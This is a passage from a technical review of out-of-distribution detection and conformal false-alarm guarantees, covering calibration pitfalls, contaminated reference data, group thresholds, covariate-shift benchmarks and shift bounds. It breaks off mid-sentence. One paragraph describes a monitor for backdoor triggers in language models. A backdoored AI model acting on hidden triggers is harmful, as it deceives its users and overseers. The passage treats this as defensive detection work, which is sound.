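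The Bonferroni correction did nearly as well as the more elaborate method. It caught 96.4% of house numbers with ResNet34, against 97.1%, and 91.1% with DenseNet, against 94.6%. Both comparisons used easy data, though. When CIFAR-100 supplied the ordinary images, the combined scores caught only 72.8% of house numbers with ResNet34 and 70.8% with DenseNet.

Novello and colleagues checked the false alarm rate more directly, using the roughly 530,000 extra images in SVHN. They divided the images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold for a 10% false alarm rate, and measured the actual rate on all the remaining images. With more than 520,000 test images, the measurement error is negligible. A Beta distribution fitted to the 53 rates had parameters very close to the predicted ones, 1,000 and 9,001. The predicted distribution has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage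 points, so nearly all such calibration sets give a rate between 9 and 11%.

Novello and colleagues then considered how the same chance variation affects benchmarks, which commonly use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The measured AUROC can be too high because the test set is finite. They therefore replaced the observed false alarm rate at each threshold with an upper limit that holds for all thresholds at once with 99% confidence, and recalculated the AUROC.

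On the OpenOOD benchmark, the correction usually lowered the result by one to two percentage points. For example, the result for a nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.7% to 89.7% against the OOD datasets most similar to it. Corrections were larger and more variable on ADBench, an anomaly detection benchmark whose test sets are generally much smaller.

The uncorrected figure is about as likely to be too low as too high, so the correction gives a cautious limit rather than a better estimate. It accounts only for the error that comes from having a finite number of ordinary images. The OOD images are a finite sample too, but the calculation uses their share above each threshold without correcting it.

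The size of the correction also doesn't show whether one method beats another. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the two leading methods scored 93.14% and 93.10% before correction and 92.25% and 92.19% after it. The difference is tiny, but both methods used the same test images, so they probably share much of their chance error. Testing the difference would need a paired comparison.

### Calibrating on images the network has learned

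A network tends to give its training images lower scores than new ones, because its outputs for them are more confident and their features may lie closer to the class averages. A threshold calibrated on training images is therefore too low. Suppose 5% of the training images score above 0.3, but 12% of new ordinary images do. A detector calibrated on the training images for a 5% false alarm rate would have a rate of 12% on new ones. Calibrating on more training images would make the estimate of the threshold more precise but would not correct this error.

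Magesh and colleagues may have made this mistake. They took 5,000 calibration images from the training set and used 45,000 others to compute the class averages for the Mahalanobis scores, so the calibration images didn't affect the averages. But the paper describes the networks as "pre-trained" without saying which images they were trained on. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and public classifiers are usually trained on all of them, so the CIFAR-10 networks were probably trained on the calibration images.

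The false alarm results don't rule out a problem. The procedure's cut-offs for ResNet34 are so strict that the false alarm rate would average less than a third of the limit if the eleven scores were independent, but the measured rate with SVHN was close to the limit. The scores may depend on one another in a way that raises the rate, or the calibration images may have scored lower than the test images. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

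Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, more carefully measured the effect of reusing training images. They used object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and name its class. They took the reference boxes for calibration from training images and the test boxes from validation images that the detector had not seen.

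They divided the boxes into groups by size and by whether the box touched the edge of the picture. This gave 31 groups across two detectors and two picture collections, and they tested each group at false alarm levels of 1, 5 and 10%. For each of the 93 combinations, they calculated the range that would contain the measured false alarm rate 95% of the time if the reference and test boxes were exchangeable. None of the measured rates was above its range, and 23 were below.

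So in this case, reusing training pictures did not raise the false alarm rate and may have lowered it. The calculated ranges are too narrow because they treat boxes from the same picture as independent. That could put some rates outside their ranges, but it would not explain why all 23 were too low. Fourteen of them came from one detector on one collection, so there may be a cause specific to that combination.

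The result might not carry over to other scores. Lee and colleagues measured distances in a layer before those specific to the known classes, and computed the class averages from separate images. Training directly raises the softmax confidence on training images, so a confidence score would probably be affected more. Keeping some ordinary images out of training removes this uncertainty.

### Outliers in the calibration set

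A bank's archive of legitimate transactions may contain a few unnoticed frauds. Such outliers usually have high scores, so they raise the threshold and lower the false alarm rate.

With 999 calibration examples and a target of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest calibration score. If five of the 999 are outliers that score above every ordinary input, the threshold is the fifth-highest score among the 994 ordinary examples, and the false alarm rate is 5/995, or about 0.5%. With ten such outliers, the threshold is the lowest outlier score, and there are no false alarms.

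At that point the detector still catches most similar outliers, because a new one drawn from the same source as the ten has a 10/11 chance of scoring higher than the lowest of them. But with 50 outliers in the calibration set, a new one has to score higher than the tenth-highest, and the chance of this is only 10/51, or about 20%. Power therefore drops sharply once the share of outliers in the calibration set goes well above the target false alarm rate.

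Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general bound. Let the calibration set contain $n_0$ ordinary examples and $n_1$ outliers, and let $g$ be the expected share of those outliers that score above the threshold. Their result is equivalent to

$$\text{false alarm rate} \le \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(g-\alpha).$$

The outliers make the detector flag fewer inputs if $g$ is greater than $\alpha$, as it is for any detector that catches outliers more often than it is supposed to flag ordinary inputs. If $g$ is smaller, the false alarm rate can exceed the target. This could happen with the generative models that gave house numbers a higher probability than the pictures they were trained on. But the excess is small even in the worst case. If 50 of the 999 examples are outliers and none scores above the threshold, the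 bound is 1.05% for a target of 1%.

Bashari and colleagues tested the effect with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and six other image collections as outliers, which contaminated both the training and the calibration data. With a target of 1%, the false alarm rate averaged 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4% when outliers made up 1, 3 and 5% of the data. The bound implies that, at 5% contamination, only about one in eight contaminants scored above the threshold. Real detectors separate outliers much less cleanly than the one in the worked example, so the false alarm rate doesn't fall to zero. Even so, at 5% contamination, the detector would have caught nearly twice as many outliers with a clean calibration set.

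Deleting the calibration examples with the highest scores can remove outliers, but it also removes unusual ordinary examples. Suppose someone deletes the top 50 scores from a set of 999 with no outliers. The new threshold is the ninth-highest remaining score, originally the 59th-highest, so the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 5.9%. In the image experiments, Bashari and colleagues deleted as many top scores as there were outliers. The false alarm rate rose to 1.7, 2.7 and 3.6% for the three levels of contamination, because many of the deleted images were ordinary. Laxhammar and Falkman had the same problem when they added only unflagged ship tracks to their pool.

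Bashari and colleagues instead have a person label the highest-scoring calibration examples and remove only the confirmed outliers. With 50 labels, this kept the average false alarm rate at 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8%, and recovered most of the lost power. They prove that the rate exceeds the target by at most about $1/(n_0+1)$ when any outliers left behind tend to score high. The theorem allows at most $\alpha(n+1)$ labels, so using 50 labels at a 1% target requires at least 4,999 calibration examples. In an experiment on Shuttle, using more labels than the theorem allows did no harm.

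The same 50 labels help much less if the person uses them on randomly chosen examples to build a small clean set, because 50 examples are too few for a detector with a 1% target to flag anything.

### Choosing the score after seeing the calibration data

Suppose a user has twenty candidate scores and a few known OOD images. For each score, the user sets the threshold on the calibration set for a 5% false alarm rate, then keeps the score that flags the most OOD images. This favours scores whose thresholds happen to be too low, because a lower threshold flags more images, both in-distribution and OOD.

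The distribution of the true false alarm rate for one calibration set shows how large the error could be. If the twenty scores were equally good and independent, and the user always got the one with the luckiest threshold, the false alarm rate would average between 9 and 10% with 100 calibration examples, and a little over 6% with 1,000. Real scores usually agree more than independent ones would and differ in quality, so the error should be smaller, but the 5% guarantee no longer applies.

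Splitting the ordinary examples solves the problem. The user can choose the score on one part and set its threshold on the other, so no example is used for both. This makes the calibration set smaller.

Another way is to allow for all the candidates in advance. If each of the twenty thresholds has a failure probability of 0.25%, the probability that at least one fails is at most 5%, and the user may choose freely among them. For a 5% false alarm rate, this requires at least 117 calibration examples instead of 59. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it is easy to meet when there are plenty of examples.

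The user may also use the calibration data to choose the score, if the choice treats the calibration examples and the new input alike, as in full conformal prediction. For example, the user could pool the 99 calibration photographs with the new one, without marking which is new, and pick the score that best separates all 100 from the known outliers. The user has to repeat this choice for every new input.

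Integrative conformal p-values, published by Liang, Sesia and Sun in 2022, use this idea. Novello and colleagues mention them as a method for users with labelled outliers. The method can choose among several models and use the outliers to give more weight to the evidence against an input. It can improve detection power if the known outliers resemble the ones that arrive later. Otherwise power may suffer, but the marginal bound on false alarms still holds.

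Scores can adapt to unlabelled inputs in a similar way. A user can train a classifier to distinguish a separate set of ordinary examples from a mixture of the calibration examples and the whole new batch. Unusual kinds of input that appear only in the mixture tend to get high scores. Training must not use information about which members of the mixture are calibration examples, or the classifier could learn to give them lower scores. With that precaution, the ordinary inputs in the batch remain exchangeable with the calibration examples.

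### Uneven rates between classes and groups

False alarm rates can differ between classes as well as between brain scanners, and the rate for a rare class can be very high. If one class makes up 5% of the inputs, a detector can flag half of that class and 2.6% of the other inputs, and still have an overall false alarm rate of 5%.

Separate calibration is harder for classes than for scanners, because the detector doesn't know the true class of a new input.

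The detector could use the class that the network predicts. The 5% limit then applies to each predicted class, so a cat that the network classifies as a dog counts as a dog, and the detector may flag such cats far more than 5% of the time. To limit false alarms for each true class, the detector can compute a p-value against every class and flag the input only if all the p-values are at most 5%. One of these p-values is for the true class, so the false alarm rate is at most 5% for each class, whatever the network predicts. When all classes share the same score, this amounts to using the highest class threshold, which reduces detection power.

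Rare classes also increase the amount of calibration data needed, because each class needs the full sample size. If a class makes up 5% of the traffic, a random sample has to contain about 1,980 inputs to provide the 99 examples needed for a marginal limit of 1%, or about 1,180 inputs to provide the 59 needed for a 5% limit with 95% confidence.

Groups are easier to use when the detector can measure group membership directly. Lee and colleagues group boxes by four size levels and by whether they touch the image edge, since both affect the scores of ordinary objects. They compute a Mahalanobis score from the features inside each box, subtract its linear trend with box size, and then rank the box only against reference boxes in its own group.

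The experiments used PASCAL-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. With Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, and a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the measured rates varied between groups as follows.

| Reference boxes | PASCAL-VOC | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| All boxes | 0.05–20.1% | 0.0–36.6% |
| Same size level | 2.5–6.3% | 3.4–36.2% |
| Same size level and edge contact | 0.8–7.4% | 2.6–5.3% |
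| The same, with the size trend removed | 0.8–7.5% | 2.6–5.8% |

The highest remaining false-alarm rate on PASCAL-VOC, 7.5%, came from a group with 362 reference boxes and 544 test boxes. With samples of that size, chance alone could produce rates from 2.4% to 8.1%. Grouping boxes by size alone fails on BDD100K because boxes at the edge of the picture have unusual scores whatever their size.

Other scores have the same problem. Lee and colleagues set one threshold for each of nine existing methods so that 95% of all ordinary boxes passed. On BDD100K, where they could test eight of the methods, the false alarm rate in the worst group ranged from 13.5% to 66.8%, depending on the method. For the energy score it was 52.9%.

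Equalizing false alarm rates across box sizes can also improve detection. In an example constructed by Lee and colleagues, ordinary small boxes score 10 on average and ordinary large boxes score 0. OOD boxes score 2 higher on average than ordinary boxes of the same size, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1. With equal numbers of each size, a single threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate detects about 76% of the small OOD boxes and none of the large ones. Separate thresholds detect about 64% of both. On PASCAL-VOC, grouping the boxes and removing the size trend reduced the share of OOD boxes that the test missed from 80.2% to 36.7%.

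The gain disappears if belonging to a group is itself evidence that a box is OOD. With a second detector, Deformable DETR, only 2.7% of the ordinary boxes on BDD100K touched the edge of the picture, but about a third of the OOD boxes did. A shared threshold flagged more boxes at the edge, which happened to catch more OOD objects. When edge boxes were compared only with one another, the share of OOD objects missed rose from 24.6% to 28.3%. A user in this position has to choose between catching more OOD objects and having equal false-alarm rates for ordinary boxes at the edge and elsewhere.

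Also, some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct. Lee and colleagues followed the standard benchmark, which counts every box the detector draws on an ordinary picture as in-distribution. If such a picture contains an unknown object and the detector draws a box around it, correctly flagging that box counts as a false alarm.

Even a large collection can have too few reference boxes in some groups. For Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, Lee and colleagues had about 51,000 reference boxes, but 44,333 of them were in the group of smallest boxes away from the edge. The two groups of largest boxes had only 68 and 97, so the test could not flag anything in them at the 1% level. Merging these two groups would give enough boxes, but the false alarm rate could then differ between large boxes at the edge and large boxes away from it.

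## False alarms measured when familiar content looks different

When test data does not come from a random split of the same archive, a known kind of object may appear blurred, as a drawing, or in a photograph from another camera or country. These are examples of covariate shift, a change in how inputs look or how often each kind occurs, while the relation between input and label stays the same. Semantic shift means that new content belongs to none of the known classes. Covariate shift can break the exchangeability that the guarantees assume, so the false alarm rate has to be measured.

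The most direct way to measure these false alarms is to set a threshold on clean images, keep it fixed, and count how many changed images are flagged. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) contains such a test. Its detector looks for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a network, but like an out-of-distribution detector, it compares a score with a threshold. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for calibration and a nominal rate of 5%, it flagged 5.58% of another 5,000. Chance can explain the difference, because the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points at these sample sizes.

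At the same threshold, mild changes in brightness and contrast left the false alarm rate close to 5%, while severe pixelation and noise raised it. Resetting the threshold on images with the same change brought all five measured rates to between 4.5 and 5.4%. The theorem predicts this because the calibration and test images were exchangeable again.

### How ImageNet-OOD separates content from appearance

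Many OOD test collections differ from the in-distribution images in both content and appearance. A detector may flag them because of their appearance alone, and it would then also raise false alarms on known objects that look different. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) therefore built *ImageNet-OOD* from photographs that show new kinds of object but otherwise look as much like the in-distribution ones as possible.

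Their in-distribution data is ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took the new objects from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that its makers gathered in the same way. They removed the 1,000 known classes and every category broader or narrower than one of them, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the known class "ice cream". They also removed all living things because the category tree is inconsistent about them. For example, it doesn't list cattle under "herbivore".

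A network may also learn broader categories than those in its labels. A network trained to tell dogs from vehicles may in effect tell animals from vehicles, so it is unclear whether a cat is new to it. Yang and colleagues removed such cases too, then spent 20 hours choosing classes by eye, to avoid pairs like viola and violin, and six more hours removing mislabelled images. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

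Three existing datasets supplied images of known objects with a changed appearance. ImageNet-C contains digitally corrupted photographs. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, toys and tattoos, and ImageNet-Sketch contains 50,000 sketches.

For each of seven scores, Yang and colleagues set the threshold to flag 75% of ImageNet-OOD images, then counted how many correctly classified images it also flagged.

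| Score | Clean photographs (ImageNet-1K) | Corrupted (ImageNet-C) | Renditions (ImageNet-R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Largest logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |

*ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing a score. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features lie from their usual range.*

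Each row uses one threshold, so the false alarm rate really does rise from left to right. ViM's rate on corrupted images is almost four times its rate on clean ones.

However, the thresholds are set on OOD images and already flag at least 17.8% of the clean photographs, a rate few users would accept. If clean and corrupted scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, thresholds that flag 5% of clean photographs would flag about 26% of corrupted images for the softmax score, 37% for energy and 57% for ViM. Real scores may behave differently in the tails, so these rough extrapolations indicate only that a conformal threshold set on clean photographs could miss its target by a wide margin.

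### What the scores respond to

Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier still recognized it with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, the picture scored as more normal than 99% of ImageNet-OOD on energy, ViM and ReAct. Afterwards, it scored as more normal than only about 61% on ViM and ReAct. At the thresholds in the table, the zoom would therefore cause a false alarm with these two scores, but not with energy or softmax. This single picture was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such false alarms are.

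In a broader comparison, Yang and colleagues controlled for how unusual the images were. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each, based on each image's distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image in a separate network's feature space. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct were better at separating the renditions in ImageNet-R from ordinary photographs than at separating the new objects in ImageNet-OOD from them. The difference was not statistically significant for the softmax score.

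Some of this response doesn't depend on learning. In five networks with random weights, common scores of how unusual an image is tended to be higher for severely blurred photographs than for clean ones, and lower for noisy photographs. The scores were about the same for the new objects as for known ones. A change in appearance can therefore also lower the scores, which would reduce both false alarms and detection power.

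This sensitivity can make a detector look better on a benchmark. A method called ASH beat the softmax score by 5.5 percentage points of AUROC on OpenImage-O, a collection of new objects from a different source, but was 0.3 points worse on ImageNet-OOD. Much of its apparent advantage in finding new content may have come from detecting that the photographs looked different.

### Full-spectrum tests and the limits of AUROC

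Full-spectrum detection is a test in which images of known classes count as in-distribution even if their appearance has changed. In the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues added ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs of the same classes) to the clean ImageNet photographs. They kept the same OOD images.

For OOD images that are hard to tell from ordinary ones, the AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points. The AUROC of the softmax score fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Clean photographs made up a little under half of the in-distribution images, so the AUROC for the changed ones alone must have been about 47%. This means that a changed image of a known class scored as more unusual than a new object slightly more than half the time.

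MOS, a method that first sorts classes into broad groups, had the smallest drop, from 72.9 to 66.2%. Training with AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each training picture, raised the full-spectrum AUROC of a score called SHE from 61.2 to 69.7%.

None of these figures is a false alarm rate. AUROC compares two groups of scores across all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out for detectors in reinforcement learning. Even an AUROC that compares clean images with changed ones does not determine the false alarm rate. For example, *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports that most methods separate ImageNet-V2 from the original ImageNet with an AUROC of only 54 to 59%, which it calls close to random detection.

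An AUROC close to 50% may still come with many more false alarms, because it doesn't determine how many images score above the threshold. Suppose a threshold flags 5% of clean images, and the AUROC between clean images and new photographs is 59%. If both groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, the detector flags about 9% of the new photographs. If instead 18% of the new photographs score above every clean image and the rest score like clean ones, it flags 22%. If only the low scores rise, and they stay below the threshold, it flags 5%.

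### Shifts of increasing size

The tests so far treat each image as either known or new. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare this with the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains you can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. Images of an "African bush elephant" have a different label from the known class "African elephant" but almost the same content, so they measure how far each image is from the known ones.

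They measure shift with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They split its features into one half for content and one for appearance, and measure each image's distance to nearby ImageNet-1K images in each half. They use these distances to sort about 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images into eight levels of semantic shift (content) and eight of covariate shift (appearance). The split separates content from appearance well but not perfectly. The appearance half alone still identifies the right class for 7.3% of ImageNet-1K images, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

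For most methods, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest to the highest level of semantic shift. A larger covariate shift usually lowered it slightly. For the nearest-neighbour score, each additional level of semantic shift raised AUROC by 6.6 points on average, while each additional level of covariate shift lowered it by 2.2.

Long and colleagues suspected that ImageNet-21K contains too few drastic style changes, so they generated pictures in 51 styles, from stained glass to papercut. On these pictures, a larger covariate shift raised the AUROC of several scores, by 2.9 points per level for the Mahalanobis score and 1.7 for nearest neighbours. The AUROC of the softmax score barely changed.

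These results seem to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found detectors more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift. The difference may come mainly from the images, since ImageNet-R has much stronger style changes than ImageNet-21K. One "level" of content is also not the same amount of change as one "level" of appearance. Long and colleagues count every shifted image as OOD, even one with nearly familiar content, so they measure detection and give no false alarm rate for known objects. Their results do suggest that strong stylization raises scores.

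### Newer models

The figures from 2023 and 2024 describe older networks, and detection of new objects has improved since then. The best AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was about 80%, while the highest value in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) is 96.2%. But the 2026 figure compares new objects with clean photographs, so it doesn't show whether newer networks raise fewer false alarms on changed photographs.

Detectors still struggle in tests that include images with a changed appearance. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that CLIP-based detectors perform significantly worse under covariate shift. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a harder test, in which every in-distribution image has a changed appearance and the new objects appear in original ImageNet photographs. A standard CLIP-based score reached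 an AUROC of 66.3%, and the energy score reached 59.4%. The paper's own method, which also checks whether the parts of an object fit together, reached 80.1%.

Fixed thresholds can also produce too many false alarms when no images have been blurred or redrawn. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that a detector calibrated on training data had 1.94 times its nominal false alarm rate across the settings tested, which would turn 5% into 9.7%. The paper attributes the excess to drift between training and test data, though calibrating on the same images used to train the network could have a similar effect.

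With language models, a change of task alone can cause false alarms. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. It monitors the acceptance rate, which drops when a trigger is present. Without a trigger, this rate averaged about 0.83 on mathematics problems and 0.68 on summarization. A threshold just below the normal range for mathematics could flag many ordinary requests for a summary. Rates with a trigger were lower still on average, so the acceptance rate remained a useful signal across tasks, but the threshold for mathematics did not suit summarization.

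### Whether a flagged blurred dog is a false alarm

Suppose a user calibrates a detector on sharp photographs and it flags a blurred photograph of a dog. Researchers disagree about whether this is an error because they use three different definitions of in-distribution.

| Flagged input | In-distribution means drawn from the calibration distribution | In-distribution means of a known class | In-distribution means correctly classified |
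|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred dog, classified correctly | Correct detection | False alarm | False alarm |
| Blurred dog, classified wrongly | Correct detection | False alarm | Correct detection |
| Sharp dog, classified wrongly | False alarm | False alarm | Correct detection |
| Object of a new class | Correct detection | Correct detection | Correct detection |

*The first column assumes that the calibration distribution contains only sharp photographs of known classes.*

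Only the first definition matches the null hypothesis of the conformal test. Under that definition, the detector is right to flag the blurred dog, and no guarantee has failed. The flag can be a false alarm under the other two definitions, but the theorem doesn't cover false alarms of that kind.

Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, take the first view, with the training distribution as the reference. They count corrupted CIFAR-10 images as OOD and consider it a success when detection gets easier as blur gets worse, because they think a network should be less certain when its inputs change. In their experiments, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 96.2% on clean images to 69.8% on corrupted ones. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise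 argues that detectors should catch covariate shifts because such shifts can make a network unreliable. The weakness of this view is that a harmless change, such as a new image format, also counts as something to detect.

Zhang and colleagues prefer the second definition. They argue that a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call a blurred dog unknown. Systems also often withhold the network's answer for a flagged input, so flagging changed images wastes any ability the network has to classify them correctly. But in Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum test, the classifier was right for only 54% of the in-distribution images, so many of the "false" alarms would have stopped a wrong answer.

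The third definition deals with this directly, and Yang and colleagues call the corresponding task failure detection. The plain softmax score came first in all five of their failure detection comparisons, although the largest logit was slightly better at separating new objects from all ImageNet-1K photographs. The largest logit did better there because it accepted more of the photographs that the network had misclassified, which a safety system should reject. One drawback of this definition is that the same photograph can be in-distribution for one network and OOD for another.

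The terms don't reliably indicate which definition a paper uses. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) also tests "full-spectrum" detection, but it counts scans of poor quality or from a different device as OOD. A detector that ignored such differences would do well in Zhang and colleagues' test but badly in this one.

A user can choose by comparing costs. Suppose a flag sends the input to an expert who is always right, and a wrong answer from the network costs $w$ times as much as a review. Flagging a whole group of inputs then pays if

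$$w \times \Pr(\text{network is wrong}) > 1.$$

Tian and colleagues report accuracies that put the network's error rate at 3.8% on clean images and 30.2% on corrupted ones. Reviewing every corrupted image makes sense if avoiding one wrong answer is worth more than about 3.3 reviews. For clean images, the threshold is about 27 reviews. If avoiding a wrong answer is worth ten reviews, the user should want the corrupted images flagged and the clean ones left alone, as the first definition implies. If it is worth only two, flagging every corrupted image is wasteful, and the user needs a score that picks out the likely mistakes.

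The choice of definition depends on the purpose. Someone searching an archive for new kinds of object doesn't need a detector to flag blurred images of familiar objects, so the second definition fits. An engineer who wants to know when a lens is dirty needs the first.

A user with both purposes can't rely on a single score to tell the cases apart. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the scores for different kinds of OOD input overlap heavily. Tian and colleagues propose two scores, one from the length of the network's feature vector for changes in appearance and one from its direction for changes in content. With ordinary training, however, the direction score responded more strongly than the length score even to motion blur, which is a change in appearance. The length score became the more sensitive of the two only after they changed the training.

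### How often changed inputs occur

The overall false alarm rate also depends on how common the changed inputs are. If a detector flags a share $a$ of clean inputs and a share $b$ of changed ones, and a fraction $q$ of the inputs that the user considers ordinary have changed, then

$$\text{false alarm rate} = (1-q)\,a + q\,b.$$

For the energy score on corrupted images, a rough extrapolation gives $b = 37\%$. With $a = 5\%$, the overall false alarm rate is 5.3% if 1% of ordinary inputs are corrupted and 11.4% if 20% are.

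Benchmarks can estimate $b$ for the changes that researchers choose, but they can't estimate $q$. Zhang and colleagues drew their corrupted images evenly from 15 types of corruption at five severities, so the most severe blur was as common as the mildest. Almost a third of their in-distribution images were renditions from ImageNet-R. These proportions are reasonable for comparing methods, but a given camera is unlikely to produce them.

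Digital corruptions may also differ from the real conditions they imitate. Real fog, for instance, may change what is on the road as well as how it looks. Real changes also tend to persist. A dirty lens affects every picture until someone cleans it, so $q$ may be near zero for months and then near one for a week. During that week the false alarm rate is close to $b$, whatever the yearly average.

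## Bounds and corrections when the distribution has shifted

If a threshold was set on clean photographs and ordinary inputs later start to look different, the false alarm rate can rise by no more than the shift in the distribution of their scores, so a user who can bound that shift can still bound the rate. A user who knows which ordinary inputs have become more common, and by how much, can correct the p-values and restore the original limit.

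### What survives without a correction

Let $P$ be the distribution of ordinary inputs at calibration and $P'$ their distribution in deployment. The total variation distance between the two score distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of scores $A$:

$$\varepsilon = \max_A \big|P'(s \in A) - P(s \in A)\big|.$$

The scores above the detector's threshold are one such set. For any calibration set, the false alarm rate in deployment is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ higher than it would have been without the shift. Averaged over calibration sets, the rate without the shift is at most $\alpha$, so

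$$\text{false alarm rate} \le \alpha + \varepsilon.$$

The second bound uses the density ratio, which is how much more likely an input or score is in deployment than at calibration. If the ratio for the scores never exceeds $B$, every set of scores is at most $B$ times as likely as before, and

$$\text{false alarm rate} \le B\alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 1\%$, a total variation distance of 5% allows a false alarm rate of up to 6%, and a density ratio of at most 3 allows up to 3%. Under the density ratio bound, the user can restore the 1% limit by lowering $\alpha$ to a third of a percent, which requires at least 299 calibration examples instead of 99. Under the total variation bound, no choice of $\alpha$ brings the limit below 5%, because the shift may have given 5% of ordinary inputs scores above any threshold the user could pick.

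Which bound is better depends on the kind of shift. Suppose 20% of a camera's calibration photographs were taken at night, and in winter the share rises to 60%, but night photographs and day photographs each look the same as before. Night photographs are now three times as likely and day photographs half as likely, so $B = 3$. If the detector flags 5% of ordinary night photographs and no day photographs, its false alarm rate rises from 1% to 3%, which is exactly the limit that $B$ gives. The total variation distance can be as large as 40%, which would give a nearly useless bound of 41%.

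A small change in every score has the opposite effect. If scores follow a normal distribution and all of them rise by an eighth of a standard deviation, the total variation distance is about 5% and the first bound is again 6%. The second bound gives no guarantee, because the density ratio grows without limit as the score increases. The actual false alarm rate would be only 1.4%, well below both bounds, because they cover the worst shift of a given size.

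To estimate $\varepsilon$ or $B$, a user needs scores from ordinary inputs in deployment. The density ratio is hardest to estimate in the upper tail, where there are few examples.

### A bound for dependent data

These two arguments assume that the new input is independent of the calibration set and that the ordinary conformal bound would hold without the shift. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound that needs neither assumption. The user gives each calibration example a fixed weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the new input has weight 1. The p-value becomes

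$$p = \frac{1 + \sum_{i} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i \ge s_{n+1}\}}{1 + \sum_{i} w_i},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Let $S$ be the whole sequence of $n+1$ scores, and $S^i$ the same sequence after the new score and the $i$-th calibration score have changed places. Their result, which they state for prediction intervals, then reads

$$\text{false alarm rate} \le \alpha + \frac{\sum_{i} w_i\, d_{TV}(S, S^i)}{1 + \sum_{i} w_i},$$

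where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance. If the data are exchangeable, swapping two scores changes nothing and the bound is $\alpha$. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* restates the theorem and stresses that it allows any joint distribution.

For independent data, Barber and colleagues show that each swap distance is at most $2\varepsilon - \varepsilon^2$. With equal weights and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, this adds up to 9.75 percentage points, so the bound is nearly 10.8%, compared with 6% from the direct argument. The bound is looser because a swap changes the sequence in two places.

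The theorem is more informative about dependence. In the earlier example of 99 frames from one drive and a new frame from another, every frame has the same marginal distribution, so $\varepsilon$ is zero. But swapping the new frame with one of the 99 puts a frame from the second drive among those from the first, which is easy to detect if frames from the same drive have nearly equal scores. The swap distance is then close to 1 and the bound is vacuous, as it should be, because the false alarm rate in that example was about 50%.

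Unequal weights help when the user trusts some examples more than others. Suppose 900 calibration photographs come from an old camera and 100 from the current one, all independent, and the distributions of the two cameras' scores differ by 20% in total variation. Swapping the test photograph's score with an old photograph's score then changes the joint distribution of the scores by at most 36% in total variation.

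| Weight of each old photograph | Most the shift can add to the rate | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.4 points | 0.0010 |
| 0.1 | 17.0 points | 0.0052 |
| 0 | 0 points | 0.0099 |

*Calculated from the bound for independent data.*

The user has to choose these weights without looking at the data, for example by camera, or by age in a time series. Weights chosen this way don't weaken the guarantee if there is no shift. If there is a shift, they can reduce its effect but can't remove it unless the doubtful examples get zero weight.

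### Weighting by the density ratio

Tibshirani and colleagues took a different approach in 2019, for shifts that the user can describe. Let $f$ be the density of ordinary inputs at calibration, $g$ their density in deployment, and $w(x) = g(x)/f(x)$. The weighted conformal p-value is

$$p_w(x) = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge s(x)} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_{i} w(x_i)}.$$

Take 100 calibration photographs from the camera above, 80 by day with weight 0.5 and 20 by night with weight 3. A new night photograph arrives, and four calibration photographs score at least as high, three of them taken at night. The ordinary p-value is $5/101 = 0.0495$, so a detector with a 5% limit flags the photograph. The weighted p-value is

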